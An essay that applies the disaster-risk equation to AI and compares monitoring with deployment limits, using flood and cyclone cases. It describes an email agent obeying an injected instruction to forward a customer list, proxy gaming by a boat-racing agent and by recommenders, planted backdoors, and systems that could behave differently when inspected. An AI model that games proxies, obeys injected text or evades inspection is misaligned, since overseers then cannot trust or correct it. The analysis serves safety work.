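# Monitoring and limits on deployment as ways to reduce exposure to AI hazards

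## What do hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean in a risk equation?

Disaster risk is the potential for a hazard, such as a flood, a storm or a chemical leak, to kill or injure people or to destroy what they own. Those who manage it usually split it into factors, because each factor calls for different measures. Nobody can weaken a typhoon, but a government can decide where houses go and how strongly builders must build them. The usual split has three factors:

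Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Some AI safety researchers have borrowed this equation. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning (ML) researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, set out the ML safety agenda, a research programme, with several co-authors in papers from 2021 and 2022 and then in a textbook. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, both include the equation. The agenda links each field of research to a factor. It links monitoring, which means detecting hazards in an AI system, to exposure. Disaster managers, by contrast, mostly reduce exposure by keeping people out of a hazard's path through land-use planning and evacuation.

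### The three factors

A working group of government experts agreed on the standard definitions in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) keeps them in an online glossary.

UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The definition covers earthquakes as well as technological hazards such as dam failures and factory explosions, so it extends fairly easily to software. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard more briefly as a source of danger with the potential to harm.

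UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. A house on a flood plain is exposed to floods whether or not its walls can withstand one. An AI system has no equivalent hazard-prone area, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count any people, property or systems subject to a hazard as exposed, wherever they are. For AI, the closest equivalent to living on a flood plain is being in contact with the system or within reach of what it does.

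UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, a community or a system more susceptible to a hazard's impact. Vulnerability affects how badly people suffer once a hazard reaches them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the distinction with an industrial plant that might leak. Using less dangerous chemicals reduces the hazard, building the plant far from any town reduces exposure, and giving the workers protective clothing reduces their vulnerability. The clothing does not reduce their exposure, because they still work in the same place.

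The multiplication sign in the risk equation is not meant literally. The factors have no agreed units, and Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the sign "merely indicates interaction". Hendrycks also says in the textbook that the equation is not mathematically rigorous. It means only that risk rises and falls with each factor, so halving exposure need not halve the risk. The UN General Assembly text uses no multiplication sign and treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, where capacity is the strengths and resources people have for managing the danger. The AI texts can include something similar by dividing the product by "ability to cope".

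The textbook also has a longer version, which breaks the hazard into probability and severity and adds up the results for every hazardous event h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Hendrycks explains the terms with the example of a slippery floor. Probability is the chance that a person already on the floor will slip. Severity depends on whether the floor is marble or carpet, and vulnerability depends on the age and bone density of the person who falls. Exposure accounts for people being on the floor at all, and it rises with the number who cross and the time the floor stays wet. In this scheme, exposure and probability matter before an accident, while severity and vulnerability matter during it.

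Other risk formulas include exposure in a different term. The older equation multiplies only probability by severity. Hendrycks applies it to a volcano in uninhabited country and counts exposure as part of severity, so an eruption has low severity because nobody lives nearby. *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), instead treats exposure as one of the things that determine the probability of harm. Giving exposure its own factor is therefore a choice, and the practical advantage is that analysts have to ask who is exposed and whether they need to be.

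### When exposure is zero

Even when the multiplication is meant loosely, the risk from a hazard is zero if any factor is zero, however large the others are. In Hendrycks's example, a shark is a hazard, but it poses no risk if no one goes into the water.

The same is true on a larger scale. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on UNDRR's disaster-risk website, compares two typhoons that formed in the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Both were Category 5 storms, the strongest class. Lekima, in October, had winds of around 240 kilometres per hour and did not affect people or assets. Haiyan, in November, peaked at 315 kilometres per hour and crossed the central Philippines. It affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties and over 1.5 billion dollars in damage.

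Haiyan was stronger than Lekima and also had people in its path, so comparing the two storms cannot establish how much of the death toll came from exposure. But nobody was in Lekima's path, so exposure was zero, and the storm would have harmed no one on that track even if it had been as strong as Haiyan.

Exposure is harder to measure when it is above zero. The death toll from Haiyan is fairly certain. The Philippine disaster council confirmed 6,300 deaths, according to a relief report in ReliefWeb's *Philippines*, though local accounts put the number higher. Estimates of how many people the storm affected vary much more. *2013 State of the Climate*, from the US government's climate website, gives more than 16 million, while PreventionWeb gives 11 million. The same article reports that Haiyan swept away even government-designated storm shelters, so people who moved to a shelter could still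 be exposed to the storm.

PreventionWeb argues that exposure tends to matter more than vulnerability for extreme hazards. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami endangered everyone it could reach, regardless of income or social class, and only timely evacuation could have saved lives.

Exposure to a useful technology can rarely be reduced to zero. An AI system can't harm anyone if nobody uses it and it connects to nothing, but then it is also useless. The practical goal is to reduce exposure, which is easier with a way to count it.

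### Counting exposure by number and time

UNDRR measures exposure by the number of people or types of assets in an area. This works for a single, brief event such as a typhoon but less well for a continuing danger, because someone who spends ten minutes beside a faulty machine would count the same as someone who works beside it all year.

Fields that deal with continuing dangers also include time in their measures of exposure. The ISO draft tells designers to consider how many people need access to the hazard zone, how long they spend there and how often they enter. Epidemiologists divide cases of a disease by "person-time", which Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* defines as the sum of the time each individual spent at risk. This can be calculated by multiplying people by time, so 100 person-years can mean 100 people for one year, 50 people for two years or 200 people for six months,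 according to CTSpedia's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time*. Radiation protection uses a similar measure, collective dose, which ICRPaedia's *Collective dose* defines as the number of people a source irradiates times their average dose.

Exposure to an AI system can be counted in the same way, as the number of people or things in contact with a hazard multiplied by the time they spend in contact. This product does not appear in the AI texts, but Hendrycks's wet floor example includes both factors, and a measure can reduce either one. Closing the corridor to visitors reduces the number of people who cross the floor, and mopping it dry sooner reduces the time people are exposed. Some measures reduce only the time. For example, *Risk Decomposition*, on the AI Safety Book website, suggests that drivers reduce their exposure to icy roads by making only essential journeys.

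For software, it may be better to measure exposure by the number of actions than by time. Hendrycks notes that a self-driving car is much more likely to make a mistake on a journey with 1,000 decisions than on one with 10. If the car gets each decision right 99.9% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% over 10 decisions and about 63% over 1,000. The car is equally reliable on both journeys, so the difference in risk comes entirely from exposure.

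The product of people and time is useful only for comparison. It treats 200 people exposed for six months as equal to 100 people exposed for a year, which is reasonable when harm builds up steadily but misleading when it comes all at once. ICRPaedia similarly describes collective dose, a measure of radiation exposure across a group, as solely an instrument for optimising protection.

### An AI agent with access to a company's email

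An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks, such as sending messages or editing files. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and shared files. The agent sorts incoming mail, drafts replies, finds documents and sends them to whoever asks.

The agent might attach the wrong contract, delete a folder it mistook for a duplicate, or treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction and forward a customer list. Its tendencies to make such mistakes are the hazard. Exposure is everything within the agent's reach while they last: mailboxes, files, and the people whose affairs are in them. Vulnerability is how much harm a mistake does. A deleted folder matters little if the company keeps backups, and a leaked file matters little if the recipient cannot decrypt it. In a similar example from Hendrycks and Mazeika, data leaks through an outside supplier.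 Choosing more trusted suppliers reduces the hazard, keeping suppliers out of the rooms that hold sensitive data reduces exposure, and encryption reduces vulnerability.

The employee who uses the agent is the person most obviously exposed to it, since it reads their mail and writes under their name. The company is also exposed, through its files, accounts and legal duties. So are customers, job applicants and anyone else who has written to the company, most of whom do not know that the agent exists. The ISO draft similarly requires machine designers to consider "operators and others" whose exposure is reasonably foreseeable.

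Monitoring means identifying hazards in the system, either by inspecting it before release or by watching it in use. Hendrycks and Mazeika include malicious use, hidden functions and unexpected goals among the things to look for. Before selling the email agent, a developer might send it messages containing malicious instructions to see whether it obeys them. Once the agent is in use, a second program might read the log of its actions and raise an alarm if the agent sends an unusual number of files.

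Deployment scope covers who may use the agent, for what purposes, with which connections and with how much autonomy, each of which can vary separately. A release restriction limits who may use a model or for which purposes. For example, the developer might sell the agent only to businesses it has checked, or forbid its use on medical records. Integration is the set of tools, data, networks and other systems that the agent can reach. The company could connect it to one shared inbox or to every mailbox, and could allow or block messages to outside addresses.

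Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person's approval. It differs from capability, which the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) equates with performance on benchmarks, because a very capable agent may still have to wait for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set autonomy deliberately, independently of the agent's capability and environment. It describes five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The email agent has little autonomy if an employee approves every outgoing message, even if it can read the whole archive, while an agent that files documents unsupervised has a good deal of autonomy, even if it can access only one folder.

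Guidance for companies that run agents covers both monitoring and limits. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege under design and development. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. The report lists runtime assurance and human oversight later, under operation and monitoring.

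Suppose the company has 200 mailboxes, the agent can reach all of them, and it begins to leak their contents at 9 a.m. If nobody notices until 7 p.m., the exposure is 200 mailboxes for 10 hours, or 2,000 mailbox-hours. If the company had connected only 20 mailboxes, the exposure would be 200 mailbox-hours. It would also be 200 mailbox-hours if the company had connected all 200 mailboxes but a monitor had raised the alarm and an employee had switched the agent off by 10 a.m.

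The totals match, but the two measures work differently. The smaller connection was in place before anything went wrong, but it left 180 employees without help with their email. The alarm let everyone use the agent, but it had to go off, and somebody had to act on it. If the agent could copy every mailbox in its first minute, stopping it after an hour would do little to reduce exposure. Is monitoring such a system or limiting what it can access the more direct way to reduce exposure?

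## Why does the ML safety agenda say that monitoring reduces exposure?

The claim that monitoring reduces exposure first appeared in a footnote to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper divides research on ML safety into four areas and describes each by what it does about hazards. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, and monitoring research helps people identify them. Alignment research steers ML systems towards goals that people actually hold. Systemic safety research deals with hazards in a system's surroundings, such as insecure computers or poor decisions by the institutions in charge. These descriptions do not use the risk equation.

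In an appendix footnote, the ML safety agenda defines risk as the prevalence of a hazard times the amount of exposure to it times its harmful effect. The agenda illustrates this with a wet floor. A warning sign represents monitoring, because people who heed it have less exposure to the floor. A fan that dries the floor sooner represents systemic safety, and the lower physical vulnerability of young adults compared with the elderly represents robustness. Alignment has no counterpart in the example. The footnote ends by giving the role of all four areas: robustness makes systems less vulnerable, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment makes systems inherently less hazardous, and systemic safety reduces systemic hazards.

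A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika moved the assignment into the main text of their paper. They changed only the entry for systemic safety, which they said can reduce hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In the textbook, Hendrycks keeps the same assignments for robustness and monitoring but replaces alignment with control, which includes work on reducing a system's tendency to seek power. He treats systemic safety as a separate approach that focuses on the world around the AI.

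This history suggests that the authors chose their research areas first and fitted them to the equation afterwards. Robustness fits vulnerability fairly well, since a robust system suffers less from an attack, and alignment fits hazard fairly well, since an aligned system is less dangerous to begin with. That left exposure for monitoring. Apart from the warning sign, the authors give little reason for placing monitoring under exposure rather than hazard, and they offer no measurements.

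It is also unclear who or what is exposed. Hendrycks writes that robustness reduces the vulnerability of AIs to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, so the AI is in danger. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that anomaly detection reduces an operator's exposure, so in that case a person is exposed. The claim that monitoring reduces exposure is easier to accept when the AI needs the protection. For example, a self-driving car that recognises a road it cannot handle and pulls over spends less time on that road. The claim needs more argument when the AI is the hazard and people are exposed to it.

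### What the agenda counts as monitoring

Anomaly detection means spotting inputs or behaviour that are unusual for a system. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that warn operators, flag new kinds of misuse and trigger a fail-safe, a fallback that keeps the system safe when something goes wrong. The techniques were weak in 2021, when detectors for large-scale images could not reliably identify random noise as unusual.

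Calibration means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right. When a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. The agenda groups calibration with honest outputs because both help a model's supervisors know when to trust it and when to override it.

The rest of the monitoring work aims to find backdoors and emergent capabilities hidden inside a model. A backdoor, or trojan, is bad behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only on a chosen trigger. A facial recognition system on a door might work normally except that it always lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Emergent capabilities are abilities that nobody set out to give a model. GPT-3 models, for example, became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, without being explicitly trained to. The agenda suggests that large research groups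 scan their models for hazardous capabilities, and that researchers test the scanning methods on models with deliberately planted hidden functions.

Backdoor searches and capability scans belong mainly before release. Hendrycks and colleagues present backdoor detection as a way to avoid deploying compromised models, and they warn that deploying a model safely is difficult without knowing what it can do. Some capabilities are still discovered only after release. For example, users of one image-and-text model found after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. Developers also work on calibration and honesty before release, but the benefit comes during use, when someone decides whether to act on an answer. Anomaly detection mostly runs while the system is in use.

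The timing matters because hardly anyone outside the developer is in contact with a model before its release. An inspection at that stage can only prevent later exposure, and only if it changes what the developer does next. The agenda recommends addressing the hazard by using training to prevent or remove a dangerous capability once a scan finds it. It adds that it may be hard to tell whether the capability is gone or just better hidden.

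The two papers also classify honesty differently. The 2021 paper puts it under monitoring, while Hendrycks and Mazeika list dishonesty among the hazards that alignment addresses. Much the same research is therefore treated as reducing exposure in the first paper and reducing the hazard in the second.

### The authors' own examples of lower exposure

The same authors give quite different examples of reducing exposure outside AI. These include building a chemical plant far from towns, keeping vendors out of rooms with sensitive data and, on the AI Safety Book website, avoiding icy roads. For car crashes, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that driving more slowly reduces the hazard, wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability, and choosing less dangerous roads reduces exposure. For a virus, Hendrycks suggests masks, hand-washing, avoiding large gatherings and, if the disease is deadly, quarantine.

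Each of these measures keeps the hazard apart from whatever it could harm, or makes encounters rarer, without any monitoring. Each works even if nobody ever detects a leak or a patch of ice. Monitoring is possible in the same cases, with a gas detector at the plant, an ice warning on the dashboard, or a test for the virus. These are useful, but staying at home, rather than the positive test, is what keeps an infected person away from others.

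The closest AI equivalents of these examples are limits on deployment. Denying an email agent access to a mailbox, for instance, is much like barring a vendor from a server room. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend least privilege, but they list it among general principles of safe design, separately from the four research areas.

The categories of hazard and exposure overlap even in the simple example of the wet floor. In the 2021 footnote, the fan represents systemic safety, which reduces hazards. But the textbook treats how long the floor stays slippery as part of exposure, so a fan that dries it sooner would reduce exposure.

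### Proxy gaming

Hendrycks analyzes one AI hazard, proxy gaming, factor by factor. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a system games the proxy when it scores well without delivering what they want. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI agent that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats, without needing to finish the race. They also describe platforms that used clicks as a proxy for enjoyment and ended up addicting many users and making them worse off.

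The textbook lists remedies under each factor:

- **Exposure:** get better at monitoring unusual behaviour, and flag signs of gaming at an early stage.
- **Hazard:** give the AI better goals, and control how much power it has, so that gaming does less harm.
- **Vulnerability:** make the proxies more accurate, make the AI more robust to attack, and depend less on AI.

Suppose a video site's recommender system games clicks. The company could stop the system from starting the next video automatically, which comes under hazard because it limits the system's power. It could also go back to human editors for the children's section, which comes under vulnerability because it reduces dependence on AI. A disaster manager would first ask how many people see the recommendations and for how long, and would say that the second change reduces exposure, because children no longer see the system's recommendations.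 The textbook's example includes limits on deployment, but it puts them under hazard and vulnerability, and monitoring is the only measure it lists under exposure.

Classifying power under hazard is defensible, because an agent that cannot make payments is less dangerous, just as a plant is less dangerous when it uses milder chemicals. Dependence is harder to classify because the word covers two things. If a hospital's staff can still work without the AI system, the hospital suffers less when the system fails, which is lower vulnerability. If the hospital uses the system for fewer patients, that is lower exposure. Hendrycks treats more frequent use of a system as greater exposure when he discusses self-driving cars in the next part of the same chapter. By that standard, using AI less should reduce exposure too.

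### Can monitoring reduce exposure after all?

The textbook's full wording is more careful than the claim that monitoring reduces exposure. Hendrycks writes of reducing exposure to hazards "by monitoring and avoiding them". Monitoring can be a necessary first step, because people can't avoid a hazard they don't know about. But exposure is reduced by the avoidance, which can fail even when the monitoring succeeds, as when people see a warning sign and cross a wet floor anyway. The people affected by AI often can't avoid the hazard themselves. For example, if a monitor exposes bias in a hiring system, job applicants still can't avoid the system, so the employer has to stop using it.

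Some definitions of risk separate exposure from avoidance. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) suggests a definition in which the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and their chance of escaping or reducing the harm. A warning that lets someone step aside would fit better under avoidance than exposure.

Detection can also have a factor of its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a formula that one AI provider uses to score hazards from 1 to 64:

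Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A higher score means more risk, so a hazard that is easy to detect gets a low detectability value. Better monitoring therefore lowers the score, which is broadly in line with the ML safety agenda, but the provider does not describe this as reducing exposure. The formula has no separate term for the number of people a hazard reaches.

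Inspection before release might instead work like a flood map, which shows planners where not to build. If a developer finds a backdoor and cancels the release, the people who would have used the model are not exposed to it at all. Removing the backdoor would reduce the hazard, and selling the model only for uses where nobody could exploit the backdoor would reduce exposure. Releasing the model anyway would reduce neither. The scan's effect on exposure therefore depends on what the developer does after it.

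Calibration helps separate a model's risky cases from its safe ones, much as a flood map separates dangerous ground from safe ground. A single verdict on the whole model does not. Hendrycks and colleagues connect calibration with a model's "domain of competence", the set of inputs it can handle. Suppose a model reads 1,000 medical scans and gives 900 answers with 99% confidence and 100 with 70% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 9 of the confident answers and 30 of the unsure ones will be wrong. A hospital that sends the 100 unsure cases to a doctor avoids about 30 of the model's 39 expected errors, though the doctor will make some mistakes too, and the model still handles the other 900 scans. The link to exposure is strong here because monitoring lets the hospital identify which patients to keep away from the model's judgement. An overconfident model might report 99% for every scan,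 and the hospital could not then use its confidence to pick out the risky cases.

The comparison with maps is also limited because an AI system, unlike a flood plain, might behave differently when inspected. Both papers cite Volkswagen, which built cars that met emissions limits only during tests, as a sign that systems can evade monitoring when there is an incentive to do so. If a dangerous model passes inspection this way, monitoring could increase exposure, because the developer may release the model more widely than if it had not been tested.

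Alarms offer a more straightforward route, because they can shorten contact. If N people are in contact with a faulty system, exposure is roughly

Exposure = N × (time to detect the fault + time to stop the system)

With 1,000 users, 10 hours to detect a fault and 2 hours to stop the system, exposure is 12,000 person-hours. Detecting the fault in 1 hour reduces this to 3,000. Detecting it in 1 minute leaves just over 2,000, because stopping the system still takes 2 hours.

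Monitoring fits the proxy-gaming example best, since Hendrycks stresses catching the problem early. It suits harms that build up slowly, such as addictive recommendations, but does little against a backdoor that causes all its damage in one action, unless the monitor can block that action before it takes effect.

Operators also have to be able to trust the alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, and only 9 will be real. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors with a low false alarm rate because operators who see too many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue. They then take longer to stop the system, which increases exposure.

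So the agenda's claim is too strong for monitoring alone, but it is reasonable when monitoring is combined with a decision to stop a system, withhold it or send some of its work elsewhere.

### How other AI risk frameworks define exposure

Other writers who apply these factors to AI mostly define exposure by who or what is in contact with a system. The clearest example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. It defines exposure as how far an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". A company can reduce this kind of exposure by using AI for fewer tasks or by relying on it less. Monitoring the system more closely would reduce exposure only if the company then cut back its use or reliance.

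Dependence counts as exposure here, while Hendrycks counts it as vulnerability. These classifications differ less than they seem to, because Saeri and colleagues divide vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much an actor would be harmed if the hazard occurred.

Combining exposure and sensitivity in one rating makes the results harder to interpret. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and providers of computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of them. Users may score higher because they have more contact with AI or because a failure would harm them more, and a single rating cannot separate these explanations. Sectors that use less AI, such as accommodation and agriculture, scored lower, which hints that contact matters, but those sectors may also differ in sensitivity.

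Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, keep exposure as a separate factor, which they define as the people and resources that a hazard could harm. Their main example is the recommender systems on very large online platforms, which EU law defines as those with more than 45 million users a month in the EU. Such a system may not be very hazardous and its users may not be especially vulnerable, but the risk is still high because so many people use it. By this definition, the number of people who see the video site's recommendations counts as exposure.

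Zanotti and colleagues also find exposure hard to estimate for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, because people keep finding new uses for it. This is another reason to limit permitted uses, because a developer that knows what a system is for has a better chance of working out who is exposed to it.

They still classify measures differently from both the ML agenda and what a disaster manager might expect. They count withdrawing a dangerous technology from the market as reducing the hazard, though it also ends people's contact with it. They also count moving polluting factories away from population centres as reducing the hazard, while Hendrycks and Mazeika use almost the same example to illustrate lower exposure. The ML agenda is therefore not the only one to classify some measures in debatable ways.

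Many organisations do not separate the factors. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, examined 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-profit groups, and found that none specified which risk factors it considered. The researchers inferred the factors from each framework's questions and concluded that 15 of the 16 touched on exposure. They define exposure much as it is defined for disasters, as the people, property or systems within zones that AI hazards affect. But they define vulnerabilities as weaknesses inside an AI system and hazards as dangers external to it, so the AI is partly what needs protecting, as in the textbook's account of robustness.

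Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, start from the risk model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They define exposure as whatever a hazard might affect, which for lawyers includes rights and principles as well as people. One of their examples is an AI system that helps courts estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The hazards include poor training data and a model whose workings nobody can inspect. The exposed rights and principles include equality and the right to a defence, and a defendant's ethnicity or poverty may add vulnerability.

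Ferrigno and colleagues use a version of the model with a fourth factor, response, which covers measures that counteract the risk, such as governance and deployment measures. Monitoring would fit there too, so a court could put both a check for biased scores and a ban on using the scores in sentencing under response, without deciding which of them reduces exposure.

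## How do disaster managers and safety engineers reduce exposure?

Disaster managers first try to keep people and property out of hazardous areas, and rely on warnings where they can't. PreventionWeb lists land-use planning and location decisions as the way to avoid exposure. Where exposure is unavoidable, it recommends other measures, including evacuation after a timely warning. UNDRR's *Theme of the day* (2022) likewise advises countries to avoid creating new risk and reduce existing risk, and to use early warning where that isn't possible.

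Planners need to know where a river floods, and officials who issue warnings and order evacuations also need to know when it will flood.

### Keeping people and buildings off dangerous ground

Local governments can use zoning to decide what owners may build in each area, so a council can keep a flood plain for farms and playing fields. Governments can also buy empty land before anyone builds on it, or stop subsidising construction there. In a buyout, an agency pays the owners of houses in a flood's path to leave and then demolishes the houses.

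In 1982, under the Coastal Barrier Resources System, the United States ended federal flood insurance, infrastructure spending and disaster aid for some risky stretches of coast. Building there remained legal. Four decades later, Hannah Druckenmiller and colleagues compared these areas with stretches of coast that had similar land cover, flood risk and earlier development. The designated areas had 83% fewer buildings per acre, according to *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024), a summary from the research institute Resources for the Future.

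After the U.S. removed subsidies for building in designated risk zones, some of the building moved to neighbouring areas. Claims Journal's *Removing U.S. Subsidies Curbed Building in Climate Risk Zones, Study Finds* (2024) puts building density in those areas 37% higher than in comparable places. The neighbouring areas also suffered less flood damage, probably because the open land beside them absorbed some of the water, so the move still lowered the risk. RFF reports that the designated areas became richer and less affordable for renters. In a few states, development in the designated areas increased, perhaps because state and local governments replaced the missing subsidies.

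Economists usually judge buyouts by a benefit-cost ratio, the savings for each dollar spent. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) puts the ratio at about 7 to 1 for federal grants to acquire or demolish buildings exposed to river floods. The institute looked at a sample of projects and applied the average to all $11.5 billion of grants, which gave expected savings of $82 billion. Avoided property damage made up 65% of the savings, while avoided casualties and post-traumatic stress made up 6%.

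The institute also estimated that a much larger programme, removing about a million homes from flood zones, would cost $180 billion and save $1.16 trillion over a century, according to Scientific American's *Removing 1 Million Homes from Flood Zones Could Save $1 Trillion*. That would save roughly $6.50 for each dollar spent, compared with about $2 for raising houses or flood-proofing basements, which leave the house where it will probably flood again. Yet the Federal Emergency Management Agency had bought only 43,000 properties since the late 1980s, because money was short, the paperwork was heavy, and many owners didn't want to move.

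Governments can also reduce exposure by buying flood plains before anyone moves in. *A Benefit-Cost analysis of floodplain land acquisition for U.S. flood-damage reduction* (Johnson, Wing and colleagues, 2019) compared the cost of buying undeveloped flood plains with the flood damage this would avoid by 2070. The average ratio of avoided damage to cost was only 1.3 to 2.2, depending on how much of the flood plain the government bought, mainly because the analysis counted the cost of all unprotected natural land, including land that nobody was likely to build on. For land that floods once every 5 to 20 years, the ratio was 4.3. Zoning could achieve much the same for less, since the government would not have to buy the land.

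Planning also depends on finding the hazard. Johnson and colleagues note that nearly 40% of the contiguous United States had no official maps of river flood zones. Newer maps had raised the estimated number of people at risk from a 100-year flood (one with a 1% chance of happening in any year) from 13 million to more than 40 million. A planner with a bad map can put a new estate in a flood zone. Once the map is good, planners can use it for years without having to detect each flood as it arrives.

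### The four elements of an early warning system

An early warning system joins hazard monitoring to forecasting, communication and preparation, so that people can act in time. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017) divides it into four elements:

1. **Risk knowledge:** finding out which hazards threaten an area, and who and what is in their way.
2. **Detection and forecasting:** monitoring the hazards and predicting what they might do.
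3. **Communication:** getting an accurate and usable warning from an official source to the people at risk.
4. **Preparedness:** making sure that people can respond to the warning, for example through evacuation plans, drills and shelters.

Monitoring is part of the detection and forecasting element. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* explains that the UN's programme to extend warnings to everyone assigns each element to a different lead organisation. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) leads on detection, UNDRR on risk knowledge, the International Telecommunication Union on communication, and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies on preparedness.

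WMO's *Early warning system* describes the four elements as equally important, and UNDRR warns that a failure in one could make the whole system fail. Better detection alone therefore has limited value. As a rough illustration, if each element works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all four work together about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Raising detection to 99% increases that only to about 72%. Detection may also not be the weakest element, since fewer than a third of countries report having capabilities for risk knowledge, according to WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress*.

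When every step from detection to evacuation works, a warning can reduce exposure for large numbers of people. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within 10 minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of high-risk areas in the Galápagos hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026).

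The same article describes a Rwandan tea farmer who heard that heavy rain would come within 48 hours. She reinforced her terraces, cleared her water channels and stored her dried tea leaves. Reinforcing the terraces made them less vulnerable, while storing the leaves reduced their exposure.

### Evidence that warnings save lives

Bangladesh is one of the best-known successes in reducing cyclone deaths. The Bhola cyclone killed about 300,000 people there in 1970, and Cyclone Gorky killed about 139,000 in 1991, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. Cyclone Sidr, another very strong storm, killed about 3,400 in 2007.

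The government started building up its warning system after the 1970 Bhola cyclone. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* describes how meteorologists now combine radar, satellite and field data, and how local networks pass on the warnings by loudspeaker, flag, siren and mosque announcement. People also need shelters to go to. After cyclones in 1960 and 1961, the government had built 132 two-storey council offices with upper floors for use as shelters, and it built more after 1970.

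The falling death toll doesn't show how much warnings helped, because other things changed too. More shelters were built, and Sidr passed partly over the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest with few inhabitants. Warnings alone also don't easily explain the timing, since Gorky killed 139,000 people two decades after the government began its warning system.

Some people were less able to act on a warning. Women made up 93% of the deaths from Cyclone Gorky and almost 83% of those from Cyclone Sidr, according to *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh*. The paper credits shelters and preparedness campaigns with reducing deaths in recent cyclones, but says many women left late because their families expected them to stay indoors, keep apart from men outside the family, and look after children and the elderly.

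The average number of deaths per cyclone fell worldwide over the three decades to 2009, according to *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, a review of historical events. But two storms, Gorky and Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar in 2008, caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009. Because so few storms caused most of the deaths, the fall in the average is weak evidence about the effect of warnings.

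Countries with limited or moderate warning systems have disaster mortality 6.1 times that of countries with substantial or comprehensive ones, according to Global Issues' report on the 2026 edition of the UN's survey. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) gave a ratio of nearly six. These ratios probably overstate what warnings achieve, because countries with good warning systems also tend to be richer, with stronger buildings and better hospitals.

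Comparing changes over time solves part of this problem, because it controls for differences between countries that stay the same. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) compares flood and storm deaths in 2000–09 with those in 2014–23. Mortality fell by 73% in countries with health early warning systems and by 21% in countries without them. Countries that set up warning systems may also have improved their housing and flood defences faster than the others, so warnings may not explain the whole gap.

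Warnings protect property less well than lives, because people can evacuate but their houses stay in place. WMO estimates that a warning within 24 hours of a hazard can reduce damage by 30%. Buyouts reduce the amount of property exposed to the hazard, which helps explain why most of their measured savings come from property.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, heavy rain flooded the Guadalupe River in central Texas. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 a.m. The flood killed more than 100 people in the county. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the county's emergency management coordinator and the judge who headed emergency management both testified that they woke only when other local officials tried to reach them.

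The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp beside the river, and the camp's director. Texas legislators concluded in their *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) that the camp had no written emergency plans that met state requirements and did not evacuate in time, "despite ample opportunity to do so".

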